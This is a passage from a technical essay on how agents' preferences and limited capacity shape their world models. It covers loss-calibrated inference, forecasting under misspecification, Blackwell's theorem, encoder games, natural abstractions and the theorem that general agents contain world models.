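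### Approximating a belief for a decision

Computation can also be what the agent lacks. An agent may have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to calculate its posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. Machine-learning systems usually replace the posterior *p* with an approximation *q* from some simpler family *Q*, chosen for its general resemblance to *p*. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed choosing *q* by the decisions it leads to. Let L(θ, h) be the loss from decision *h* if the unknown quantity is θ, and let *h*_q be the decision that looks best according to *q*. The best approximation is then the one that minimises

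E_p[L(θ, h_q)] over all q in Q.

The agent uses *q* to make its decision, but the criterion scores that decision under *p*. This criterion is the selection rule applied to a limited set of models that all require the same resources. If *Q* contains the true posterior, the posterior is an optimal choice whatever the loss function.

Their example is a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. The operator can shut it down for a moderate loss, or keep it running and risk a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature, but the operator can only approximate it with a single bell curve. One standard method fits the curve to the large peak and ignores the small one. Another matches the posterior's mean and spread but still underestimates the risk of overheating, so the operator wrongly keeps the plant running. A curve chosen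 using the operator's losses leads to the right decision, although it describes the rest of the posterior less well.

Suppose an inspector wants only to estimate the average temperature, so any bell curve with the right mean will do. The operator has only two possible actions, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that infinitely many curves lead to the better action. A curve with the right mean and a wide enough spread would serve both people, provided that a meltdown is more than twice as bad as a shutdown. The selection rule can therefore favour different models for different agents, but it requires different models only when no single model is good enough for both.

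The agent can't use this criterion directly, because it can't calculate the posterior that the criterion contains. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues offer a practical method that alternates between two steps. The first refits *q* to a version of the posterior that gives more weight to states in which the current decision does well. The second uses the new *q* to look for a better decision. If the current decision is to keep the plant running, the first step gives less weight to temperatures at which the plant would melt down, which looks a lot like wishful thinking. Still, when *q* can take whatever shape the first step requires, each full round improves the decision as judged by the true posterior. The final decision may not be the best one under the final *q*, so an observer who took *q* to be what the agent believes could predict the wrong action.

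In tests on a classification task, the method beat an approximation that ignored losses, and its advantage was clearer when one kind of mistake was worse than the other. Later work, including *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022), has extended the idea to continuous decisions and other approximations. The resulting change in beliefs can be small. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) describes calibration as fine-tuning, and in its illustration the calibrated approximation captures the posterior almost as well as the standard one. Value equivalence, a similar idea for trained planning agents, requires only that a model give the right value updates.

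### When no available model fits

The operator and the inspector could share a curve, but some agents can't share any available model. Suppose that the true risk of a landslide on a mountain road is 0 after no days of heavy rain, 0.1 after one day and 0.8 after two. A school bus company should cancel its service if the risk is above 0.2, and a haulier should cancel if it is above 0.5. Both should therefore cancel only after two days of rain. Each can afford only a straight-line model,

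p(x) = a + bx,

where *x* is the number of rainy days and every value must be a valid probability.

The bus company could use p(x) = 0.15x, which gives risks of 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The haulier could use p(x) = 0.4x, which gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both then cancel on exactly the right days. If they swapped models, the bus company would cancel after one day of rain and the haulier would never cancel.

No straight line works for both. The bus company needs p(1) to be at most 0.2, or it will cancel after one day. The haulier needs p(2) to be above 0.5. On a straight line the middle value is the average of the other two, so

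p(0) = 2p(1) − p(2) < 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1,

and a probability can't be negative. The two companies therefore have to hold different models even though they want the vehicles off the road on the same days. Someone who watched only their cancellations would see no difference.

Picking the line by a neutral measure of accuracy doesn't help. If the three conditions are equally common, the valid line with the smallest squared error gives risks of 0, 0.34 and 0.68. The haulier can use this line, but it would make the bus company cancel too often.

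*Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) studies this problem for forecasters who serve the public. In its example, a fisherman should stay ashore if the chance of a storm is above 0.25, and a restaurant owner should cut staff if it is above 0.75. A forecaster usually fits a model by maximising a scoring rule. The rule is proper if the true probability gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other probability gets a worse one. Any proper rule is equivalent to a weighted average of the utilities of agents with different thresholds. With enough data, every strictly proper rule leads to the same probabilities if the forecaster's model can represent the true ones. Otherwise, the choice of rule favours some agents over others.

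They measured the effect with simulated samples of a million observations, large enough to make sampling error negligible. In one simulation, the log-odds of the event followed a cubic curve in *x*, but the forecaster could fit only one slope. The logarithmic score gave a slope of 0.60 and the squared-error score gave 0.51. For some thresholds, switching from the logarithmic score to another common one changed the action in about 15 per cent of cases. But preferences don't always matter when the model is wrong. When they spread *x* evenly around zero and kept the same curve, the model's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, and all six scoring rules gave slopes of 0.21 or 0.22.

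Preferences have less influence on the choice of model when the available models are more flexible. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, recommend fitting a model with a score that concentrates on the agent's own threshold. They expect this to help most with linear models, which tend to be badly biased, and less with flexible ones. Even a small change in the model's form can let both companies use the same model. One example is a logistic curve, which bends a straight line so that it stays between 0 and 1, and can give landslide risks of about 0.01, 0.14 and 0.73. Omniprediction also avoids the problem, by allowing forecasts from outside the class of lines.

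The companies would also agree if they could store three separate numbers. More generally, suppose agents sort the world into the same cells and can give each cell its own probabilities. If the true conditional probabilities for each cell cover everything any of the agents cares about, they lead to the best action for every utility function, and no agent can gain by using different ones. Preferences can then affect only which distinctions the agents draw. The dyke keeper and the grower, for example, would accept each other's probabilities within any cell, but they sort mornings into different cells. The two companies use the same three cells, but they disagree because a straight line has only two adjustable numbers.

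However, agents rarely know the true conditional probabilities and have to compare forecasts that other people have estimated. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) studied a family of losses that all have the mean as their best forecast, so agents who knew the truth would report the same number. He proved that these losses all rank two forecasters in the same order if both models are correct and free of estimation error, and one forecaster has all the other's information. If any of these conditions fails, the order can depend on the loss. In forecasts of US inflation, Federal Reserve staff beat professional forecasters on squared error, and the professionals beat households. The order switched under losses that penalised errors in one direction more heavily.

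### Judging a model without a better one

The selection rule seems useless to the agents it is meant for, because they would need the true probabilities to calculate how well each model would serve them. An agent that had those probabilities wouldn't need a simplified model. An agent also can't rely on a candidate model's own probabilities for this calculation. A grower whose model rules out frost will expect to lose nothing by leaving the greenhouse unheated, and so will rate the model highly. The agent could judge its models with a third, more accurate one, but it would have to spend computation running that model and find some reason to trust it, which raises the same problem again.

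The objection is a good one against an agent that tries to apply the rule by reasoning alone, but an agent can end up with the model the rule selects without doing the calculation. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat rational inattention as an "as-if" theory, in which people may have learned a good strategy from experience or inherited it through evolution. They think the theory fits repeated decisions best. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day can work out once which lines to look at, then use the answer every time with little extra effort.

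An agent without a better model can use past losses instead. The dyke keeper could try the flood forecast and record how much it saved each morning. It saves 80 units on flood mornings and nothing on the others, so the average saving is 8, with a standard deviation of 24. After 100 mornings, the keeper's estimate of the average has a standard error of about 2.4, which is too large to be sure that the forecast is worth its price of 5. After 1,000 mornings, the standard error is about 0.8, and the keeper can be fairly sure. The keeper never needs to know the true chance of a flood. Patton also ranks forecasters by average loss, which anyone with a long enough record can estimate.

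Training a machine-learning system also relies on past errors. It changes the system's parameters in whatever direction reduced the loss on examples, and neither the system nor its designers need a correct model of the world for comparison. Evolution doesn't even need a record of the errors. If the villages with inattentive keepers wash away, most of the remaining keepers will be those who watch the river.

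Selection of this kind only approximates the ideal rule, and it does worst with rare events. After a trial of 20 mornings, about 12 per cent of keepers would have seen no flood and might reasonably cancel the forecast. Prior beliefs can cause the same mistake. A keeper who thinks that floods come on 1 per cent of mornings will value the forecast at 0.8 units and refuse to pay 5 for it. That keeper will keep losing an average of 10 units a morning, instead of 7 with the forecast, including its price. Selection is also hard in new situations, such as when a driver sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin, an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues. The driver knows from long practice where to look for road signs, but is unlikely to pick out the most useful information in the next half-second.

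This answer to the regress also affects whose preferences we should expect a model to reflect. Experience, training and evolution select models by their losses during selection, and the agent's goals may have changed since then. A dyke keeper who retires to grow tomatoes will know a lot about the river but little about frost. The keeper's model will adapt to the new goal only through learning, and frost may damage some of the crop in the meantime.

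## Theory: which information agents with different preferences would all keep

The dyke keeper and the grower pay for different forecasts because they have different things to lose. But some information may be worth keeping whatever an agent wants. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has built a research programme on this idea. He observes that an everyday concept usually summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that such summaries can be very short. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet its pressure, volume and temperature capture nearly everything that a realistic measurement could reveal about its state a minute later. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way, and that a wide range of minds will settle on roughly the same ones.

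If this holds for agents with different preferences, limited capacity will make their world models differ much less than the valley examples suggest. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the programme, distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the redundant information hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Even if the description is correct, the claim about learning could be false, because an agent may have no use for a summary that describes the world well.

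### A game with too few signals

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post about convergent preferences over information structures, examines the claim about learning in a very simple game. The world is in some state *x* from a set X. An encoder φ turns the state into one of a limited set of signals, M. A policy π then chooses an action from a set A, knowing only the signal, and the agent gets utility U(x, a). The encoder is the agent's information structure. Its value to an agent with utility function U is what the best policy can earn with it:

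V_U(φ) = max over π of E[U(x, π(φ(x)))].

The game is interesting only if there are fewer signals than states and fewer signals than actions. Otherwise, the encoder can give each state its own signal or use one signal for each action, and the agent can always take the best action. No agent needs a random encoder. If an encoder sends a state to either of two signals at random, the agent does at least as well by always sending that state to the signal whose action is better for the agent in that state. Every agent therefore has a best encoder that is a partition of the states, and we can ask whether different agents choose the same partition.

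Without further assumptions, agents with different preferences need not keep the same information. Every partition is the best of its size for some utility function. Suppose a partition has *k* cells and the agent has *k* actions, one for each cell. The agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the cell and 0 for any other, so with this partition it earns 1 in every state. Another partition can do as well only if it never groups states from different cells of the original, and no other partition with *k* cells meets that condition.

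The valley has four kinds of morning, and there are seven ways to sort them with two signals. One way is by whether exactly one of flood and frost occurs. This is the only right choice for someone who has bet on whether exactly one will occur, even though it looks useless.

Even a single agent may track unrelated things at different capacities. Suppose that 12 equally likely states form a grid of three rows and four columns, and that the agent earns 4 for naming the row or 5 for naming the column. With three signals, it should track the rows and earn 4 every time, because tracking three of the four columns earns 3.75 on average. With four signals, it should track the columns and earn 5, keeping no information about the rows.

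Agents with identical preferences can also keep different information. Suppose a safe explodes if the agent enters the wrong five-bit password, and the agent has only two signals for recording the password. It can reserve one signal to mean that the password is 00000, and leave the safe alone when it gets the other. Any of the other 31 passwords would work equally well in place of 00000, so two such agents may choose different ones.

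### Blackwell's theorem

A few comparisons between sources of information don't depend on what the agent wants. The thermometer from earlier reads low before 80 per cent of frosty nights and 20 per cent of other nights. A neighbour who reads it in poor light and gets it wrong one time in ten will see a low reading before 74 per cent of frosty nights and 26 per cent of others. Nobody has a reason to prefer the neighbour's reading, because anyone with the original could reproduce the neighbour's by misreporting one reading in ten at random.

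Blackwell's theorem shows that universal preferences always have this form. Call an information structure ψ a garbling of φ if someone who sees only φ's signals could produce ψ's by scrambling them. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities γ(n | m) such that

P(n | x) = Σₘ γ(n | m) P(m | x)

for every state *x* and every signal *n* of ψ, where *m* runs over the signals of φ. The theorem is that V_U(φ) is at least as large as V_U(ψ) for every set of actions and every utility function if and only if ψ is a garbling of φ.

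One direction of the proof is easy. If ψ is a garbling of φ, an agent that receives φ's signal can scramble it and then act as it would have on ψ's. It can therefore do as well as it could with ψ, and may do better by using φ's signal directly.

For the converse, suppose that ψ is not a garbling of φ. We need to find an agent that prefers ψ.

1. Give the agent one action for each signal of ψ. Any way of behaving then amounts to a table of the probability of each action in each state.
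2. The tables that the agent can produce from φ are exactly the garblings of φ, since choosing an action at random after each signal is a way of scrambling the signals. The table for ψ itself is not among them.
3. The agent can mix any two of its policies by tossing a weighted coin, so the tables it can produce form a convex set.
4. By a standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, there are weights u(x, a) that give ψ's table a higher weighted total than every table in the set.
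5. Divide each weight by the probability of its state and use the results as utilities. The agent's expected utility is then the weighted total, so this agent gets more from ψ than it can get from φ.

The utility function constructed in this proof may be strange, but agents with ordinary preferences can also disagree about which instrument is better. Suppose that a frost alarm sounds before 60 per cent of frosty nights and 5 per cent of other nights. The gardener, who pays 2 units to cover the plants and loses 10 if frost kills them, loses an average of 1.36 units with the thermometer and 1.63 with the alarm. An orchard owner who pays 6 units to light heaters and also loses 10 to frost does better with the alarm, losing 2.49 instead of 2.88. False alarms hurt the orchard owner more than the gardener, who mostly needs to avoid missing a frost. By Blackwell's theorem, neither instrument is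 a garbling of the other.

As with the flood and frost forecasts, counting bits doesn't show whether one source is better for everyone. The alarm provides slightly more bits than the thermometer, but an information structure is better for everyone only if it includes the information its rival provides.

For partitions, the theorem means that every agent likes one at least as much as another exactly when each cell of the first lies inside a cell of the second. Two different partitions with the same number of cells never meet this condition, so agents with different preferences can always disagree about how to use a fixed number of signals. Only the partition that gives every state its own cell is best for every agent.

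### Agents that care about the same system

Agreement becomes easier if agents care about only part of what they see. The good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, is roughly that a good controller of a system must contain a model of it. A repaired version, the Gooder Regulator theorem, can be stated in terms of the encoder game. Suppose the agents observe *x* but care only about their own actions and the state *s* of some system S. For each observation, let f(x) be the list of probabilities P(s | x). The smallest information structure that serves every such agent as well as possible groups observations with the same f(x) and separates all others.

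Suppose the chance of frost is 60 per cent after a clear, still evening, 20 per cent after either a clear, windy evening or a cloudy, still one, and 5 per cent after a cloudy, windy one. Anyone who cares only about frost needs at most three signals, because the two kinds of evening with a 20 per cent chance call for the same action.

The proof follows the same reasoning. An action's expected utility depends only on the probabilities, so no agent gains from separating observations that imply the same probabilities. An encoder with fewer signals than there are distinct probabilities must sometimes send the same signal for two observations that imply different ones, and some agent will then be unable to choose correctly. If 20 per cent and 60 per cent share a signal, an agent that should act only when the chance is above 40 per cent can't tell whether to act. The same argument works when the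 system has many states, since some pair of actions changes ranking between any two different lists of probabilities.

With only two signals, the agents disagree again, though caring about the same system narrows the disagreement. Someone who should act above 10 per cent wants one signal for the 5 per cent evenings and the other for the rest, while someone who should act above 40 per cent wants a separate signal for the 60 per cent evenings. If the four kinds of evening are equally common, nobody has a reason to use one signal for both the 60 and 5 per cent evenings and the other for the remaining evenings, because either of the other two groupings serves every agent at least as well.

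Agents can share this information structure and still make different predictions. If the chances of frost in the next valley are 50, 30, 30 and 10 per cent, its residents should sort evenings into the same groups. The signal tells an agent which group the evening belongs to, but the agent must also know how likely frost is in that group. *Natural Abstraction* points out that a designer could build this knowledge into the policy, so the signal need not include the probabilities. But an agent that has to serve many goals needs the probabilities.

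### A shared world

In the games so far, an agent could care about any combination of state and action. Real agents usually care about outcomes, and different actions can produce the same outcome. *Natural Abstraction* therefore adds a set of outcomes W and a rule T that gives the outcome, or the probabilities of outcomes, for each state and action. Utility now depends only on the outcome. The agents may want different outcomes, but T is the same for all of them.

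The post's first example has 20 equally likely states in a grid of four rows and five columns. These could be the states of a lock on a storeroom with ten kinds of goods, where the lock moves to a new state every morning. To get an item, an agent enters the item's number and either a row or a column. The right column always works, the right row works 99 per cent of the time, and a wrong entry produces nothing. The agents all prefer some item to nothing but have different favourites.

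With four signals, every agent should track the row and get its favourite 99 per cent of the time. Tracking four of the five columns would succeed only 80 per cent of the time, and no other four-cell partition does better than about 94 per cent. With five signals, every agent should track the column and always succeed. Keeping all four rows and adding a signal for one column would succeed only 99.2 per cent of the time.

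All the agents therefore agree on one partition at size four and on another at size five, although the row provides no information about the column. Two agents with the same favourite will track unrelated things if one can use four signals and the other five. According to the post, there could be a longer chain of unrelated partitions, with all the agents changing from one to the next as capacity grows. A difference between two agents' world models may therefore come from their capacities rather than their preferences.

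The post's second example has four rows and ten columns. Entering the right row still gets the agent any item 99 per cent of the time. A second method never fails, but it works only if the agent enters the right row and the column number matches the item it wants. With four signals, every agent should again track the row. With a fifth, each agent should use the new signal for one state in the column of the item it most wants, such as a state in column 7 if it most wants item 7. Agents that most want different items therefore use the fifth signal differently, but it raises an agent's chance of success only from 99 per cent to 99.025.

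An agent with one favourite can do as well as possible with eight signals, which tell it the row and whether the column matches its favourite. According to the post, full agreement returns at 14 signals, but its stated rules seem to require 40, one for each state. No action works in two states from different rows, and grouping two states from the same row means that agents wanting the items that match those columns lose their sure way of getting them. Any coarser partition therefore leaves some agent worse off, even though eight signals would be enough for that agent if it could choose them.

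This second world has the features that a useful natural abstraction would need. All the agents agree on a coarse summary at a capacity far below full information, all the best finer partitions subdivide that summary, and the remaining disagreement affects success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If each signal carried even a small penalty, most agents would stop at four signals. But this world was constructed to produce this result, as the post acknowledges. The example proves that agents that want different things can share preferences over information, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real environments.

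### What "most utility functions" can mean

A single agent with unusual preferences can prevent universal agreement, so we could instead ask which encoder is better under most utility functions. Defining "most" requires a probability distribution over utility functions. Even with one, majority votes between pairs of encoders can form a cycle, so that every encoder loses to another. Suppose that three encoders have the following values for three agents.

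| Encoder | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Two of the three agents prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R, so the majority preferences form a cycle. *Natural Abstraction* gives a small example of such a cycle among real encoders when every assignment of six utilities to six outcomes is equally likely.

The post uses two measures that can't produce cycles, because each gives every encoder a number. One is the encoder's average value over the distribution of utility functions, and the other is the probability that the encoder is the best of some set. Both rankings depend on the distribution. The post covers distributions that stay the same when we relabel the outcomes, so that no outcome is more likely than another to be an agent's favourite.

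Suppose one encoder lets an agent get any of items 1 to 6, and another lets it get any of items 7 to 9. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank either encoder above the other, because an agent that wants item 8 needs the second. But if the agent's values for the items are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, its favourite is twice as likely to be among the first six as among the last three. The post proves a general version for suitably symmetric sets of encoders. If what one encoder makes possible contains *k* separate copies of what another makes possible, the probability that only the richer encoder is best is at least *k* times the probability that only the poorer one is.

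Both encoders may be best at once, so this doesn't mean that the richer one is *k* times as likely to be best. In the extreme case where every agent is indifferent between all outcomes, every encoder is always best.

These results resemble instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as money. Information that keeps more outcomes within reach is useful for more goals. But a symmetric distribution represents ignorance about what agents want, and neither evolution nor training chooses goals by shuffling labels. "Most utility functions" in this sense may be very different from the utility functions of most agents that people will encounter.

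### Whether real environments produce agreement

The encoder game treats states as an unstructured list, while the case for natural abstractions relies on the structure of the physical world. Each part of the world affects its neighbours directly but affects distant parts only through a few summaries, and most of what any agent could care about is far from any given part. If that is right, the same summaries should be useful for most goals.

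*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Two systems each play a game on a six-by-six board, moving a cursor and flipping squares between black and white. They have the same sensors and the same limit on program length. One system scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle. According to the post, the first system should develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second should develop "rim" and "middle".

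These partitions are as unrelated as the rows and columns in the storeroom, since each half of the board contains ten rim squares and eight middle ones. The example illustrates the earlier result that every partition is best for some agent. The example works because each system's score depends on a pattern that nothing else in its world makes important.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that agents need not have similar utility functions, but their goals and environments must reward fairly general abilities. A weak or specialised agent may use only some of the natural abstractions, while a highly capable one must be able to use nearly all of them, even if it learns some only when it needs them. An agent could reason without them by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. The defender also claimed that the natural abstractions in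 any environment form a discrete set, so different agents choose from the same list rather than drawing boundaries anywhere they like. The defender accepted that if agents with different utility functions failed to converge, this would count against the hypothesis.

Language gives some support to the idea of a discrete list. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a short list of candidate meanings. But babies have brains and basic needs similar to those of the adults who teach them, so the evidence can't show whether agents with very different preferences would have the same list.

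The appeal to general ability also changes what the hypothesis predicts, because an agent that could learn any useful concept may still lack most of them at a given moment. People can learn how honeybees use a dance to indicate the location of food, but few do, and *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that researchers took years to understand it. When capacity is limited, two very able agents may hold different world models even though each could learn the other's.

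Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board, so that the first would need the concepts "rim" and "middle" to predict what the second will do. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment as the post describes it, but its strength depends on how much the second system's moves affect the first one's score. The same issue arises with the paperclip counter's interest in people.

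### Observers, foods and actions

A related objection is that natural abstractions depend on the observer. In an online exchange, one critic argued that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns, but would be useless to someone who cared about the position of one molecule. The reply was that molecular motion is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict the molecule's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow.

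That limits what anyone can predict, but an agent may reach the limit with only part of the summary. In a sealed box of fixed size, a molecule of gas at equilibrium is about equally likely to be anywhere, whatever the pressure. Someone who cares only about the molecule's position needs to know the size of the box but not the pressure. The two sides eventually agreed that whether a summary is good depends on which distinctions an observer can detect, but that capable agents can extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras that detect it. The defender expected agents that extend their senses to end up tracking similar things.

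The defender also expected convergence because an agent may not know in advance what it will need. In a game that reveals the winning conditions only near the end, a sensible player gathers resources and learns about the whole board. Another participant objected that agents with the same *possible* needs may still have different actual ones, and that a bounded agent learns only the small part of the world that serves its actual needs. Both arguments seem sound, but for different agents. A player waiting to learn the winning conditions has a reason to learn broadly, while the dyke keeper, who has known for years what damage a flood does, has a reason to learn mainly about floods.

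Some critics doubt that people with different tastes ever share an abstraction. One commenter said that if one person thinks good food is pizza and another thinks it is fish, "good food" refers to a different thing for each of them. The reply was that both still share the concept of food. Suppose a table holds pizza, anchovy pizza, fish and three inedible objects. One person ranks the dishes in that order and the other in reverse, but both greatly prefer any dish to the inedible objects. Given two signals, both might well use them to separate the food from the other objects.

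The agreement covers only that distinction. Given a third signal, one person may want to set the pizza apart and the other the fish. The critic imagined sharing the world with a flatworm. Both would choose almost anything over a future designed to be bad for both, but they would still disagree about which good future to bring about. Two agents can also share a coarse concept and differ on the details in the storeroom with ten columns, but those details hardly matter, while the ones that divide the person and the flatworm matter a great deal.

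Agents may also agree more easily on some subjects than on others. A commenter who is pessimistic about AI expected an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well in purely predictive matters, such as electrons, less well for concepts about what one can do, and worst for concepts that depend on the agent's own workings. For example, an AI that experiences nothing like effort may have no concept that corresponds to "easy to understand". The reply was that such an AI might still need the concept of "easy *for a human* to understand" if it had to predict people, though it would use the concept differently. The encoder game partly supports the expectation about actions, because a distinction has value there only if it changes what the agent does. But much of the divergence the commenter feared would come from differences in abilities and design, so it could arise even between agents that have the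 same preferences.

### Convergence without natural abstractions

In 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed a weaker claim, modelled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water but look very different, because the shark's shape depends on having a spine. The post argues that minds similarly develop the same abstractions when they learn from similar environments under similar pressures and try to do similar things. Even strong convergence can disappear when one of these conditions changes.

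Good compression is useful to every mind because computation always uses resources. A description of an apple that records every atom has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a handful of numbers for its position and motion is often enough. The post therefore predicts that even aliens would discover arithmetic, geometry and solid objects. Aliens of roughly our size acting in similar environments would probably also have concepts such as container, tool and obstacle. They would need to study the Earth or learn from human data to acquire concepts such as money and promises.

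Preferences can matter more under this hypothesis, since "trying to do similar things" is one of its conditions. Both hypotheses predict that similar systems with similar training will share concepts, so such agreement is little evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The post's example is an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs but mistakes an apple for a toaster after a barely visible change. A better test would vary the agents' goals and keep their data and design the same.

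A commenter questioned whether the two hypotheses differ, since nearly all agents face pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. If those pressures alone produce an abstraction, agents will share it whatever their preferences, and calling it natural or convergent makes little difference. The disagreement is about abstractions that those pressures alone don't produce. The post gives moral goodness as an important possible case, and the commenter also doubted that very different agents would converge on the human concept of it.

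### Same predictions, different internal variables

Agents can also make all the same predictions using different variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one such agent can be sure of finding its concepts in the other's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Each latent must mediate between the observations, which means that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. For example, the unknown bias of a die mediates between different rolls.

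Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning she could work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, so we can work it out from either one. Once we know the temperature, learning the details of one region doesn't help us predict the details of the other.

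Redundancy is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Alice's latent can be computed from either one alone, so the two results are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they are constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, so Alice's guarantee covers this case only if X₁ alone determines her latent. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine it.

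Both results still hold with small errors, but a natural latent doesn't always exist. A single roll of a die doesn't reveal its bias, so the bias isn't a natural latent for individual rolls. But if someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, each batch will usually show which side is more common, unless the coin is nearly fair. Anyone whose model includes the coin's bias can predict this shared fact with little error.

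Utilities don't appear in the theorem, so if its conditions hold, the translation works even if Alice and Bob want entirely different things. But preferences may prevent the conditions from holding. The dyke keeper and the grower assign different probabilities to flood and frost on the same morning, and an agent that ignores X₂ doesn't need a latent that connects X₁ and X₂. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob ever uses Alice's concept. For example, a complete list of molecular speeds determines the temperature of a gas, but an agent with the list may never calculate the temperature.

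## Theory: what an agent must know to serve many goals

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two agents make the same predictions. If the agents want different things, something must make their predictions agree, and competence might do this. An agent that can reach many different goals in the same world may have to know how that world works, whichever goal it cares about most. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea as a theorem in *General agents contain world models*.

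The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state the world is in. Each state and action give fixed probabilities for the next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, so no mistake is permanent. The agent is a policy that returns an action for each history and goal. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans or has coherent preferences.

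Goals are built from sub-goals. A sub-goal is a set of acceptable states or actions, one of which the agent has to reach immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has depth three, because each of its two sequences contains three sub-goals.

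Real agents sometimes fail, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could achieve. If the best policy reaches a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time.

### Reading probabilities off choices

Suppose the agent operates a sluice gate that opens on 60 per cent of attempts. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the agent an either-or goal with 25 attempts. If the agent first rings a bell, it succeeds when the gate opens at most *k* times. If it first lights a lamp, it succeeds when the gate opens more than *k* times.

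When *k* is 0, the agent should light the lamp, because the gate will almost certainly open at least once. The observer then raises *k* and notes when the agent switches to the bell. When *k* is 14, the lamp has a 59 per cent chance of success and the bell has 41 per cent. When *k* is 15, the lamp has 42 per cent and the bell has 58 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches at 15, and the observer divides 15 by 25 to get 0.6.

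An imperfect agent may choose the worse option, but only when the two chances are close. If δ is 0.1, the worse option's chance must be at least nine-tenths of the better option's. Neither pair of chances above is that close, so this agent also has to switch at 15. A higher failure rate would let it switch earlier or later.

The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result. If *p* is the true probability of a transition and *p̂* is the recovered one, Richens and colleagues prove that

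|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

whenever *n* is greater than 1. The share of successes in *N* attempts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). A goal with *N* attempts has depth 2*N* + 1, since it includes the first action and then two sub-goals for each attempt, getting into position and producing a result. The bound is therefore the standard deviation divided by √(1 − δ).

An agent can be very unreliable and still need an accurate model if its goals are long. Suppose it achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 501. If a transition's true probability is 0.5, the value recovered from the agent will still be within 0.1 of it. The agent doesn't have to meet this standard on every goal, because the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals for each transition.

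The argument fails for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

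They also tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after 500 steps and 0.034 after 10,000. For the agents with the most experience, raising the depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising the depth to 600 cut the error only to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, which no method of questioning could correct.

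At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked, which is encouraging. But these agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from choices alone, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a model must contain one.

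### Two agents that want different things

Richens and colleagues consider one agent at a time, but a conclusion about two agents follows in one step. Suppose that the violinist and the gardener each own a robot, and both robots meet the standard in the same world. Let ε be the bound on the error for some transition. Each robot's recovered probability is within ε of the truth, so by the triangle inequality

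|p̂₁ − p̂₂| ≤ |p̂₁ − p| + |p − p̂₂| ≤ 2ε.

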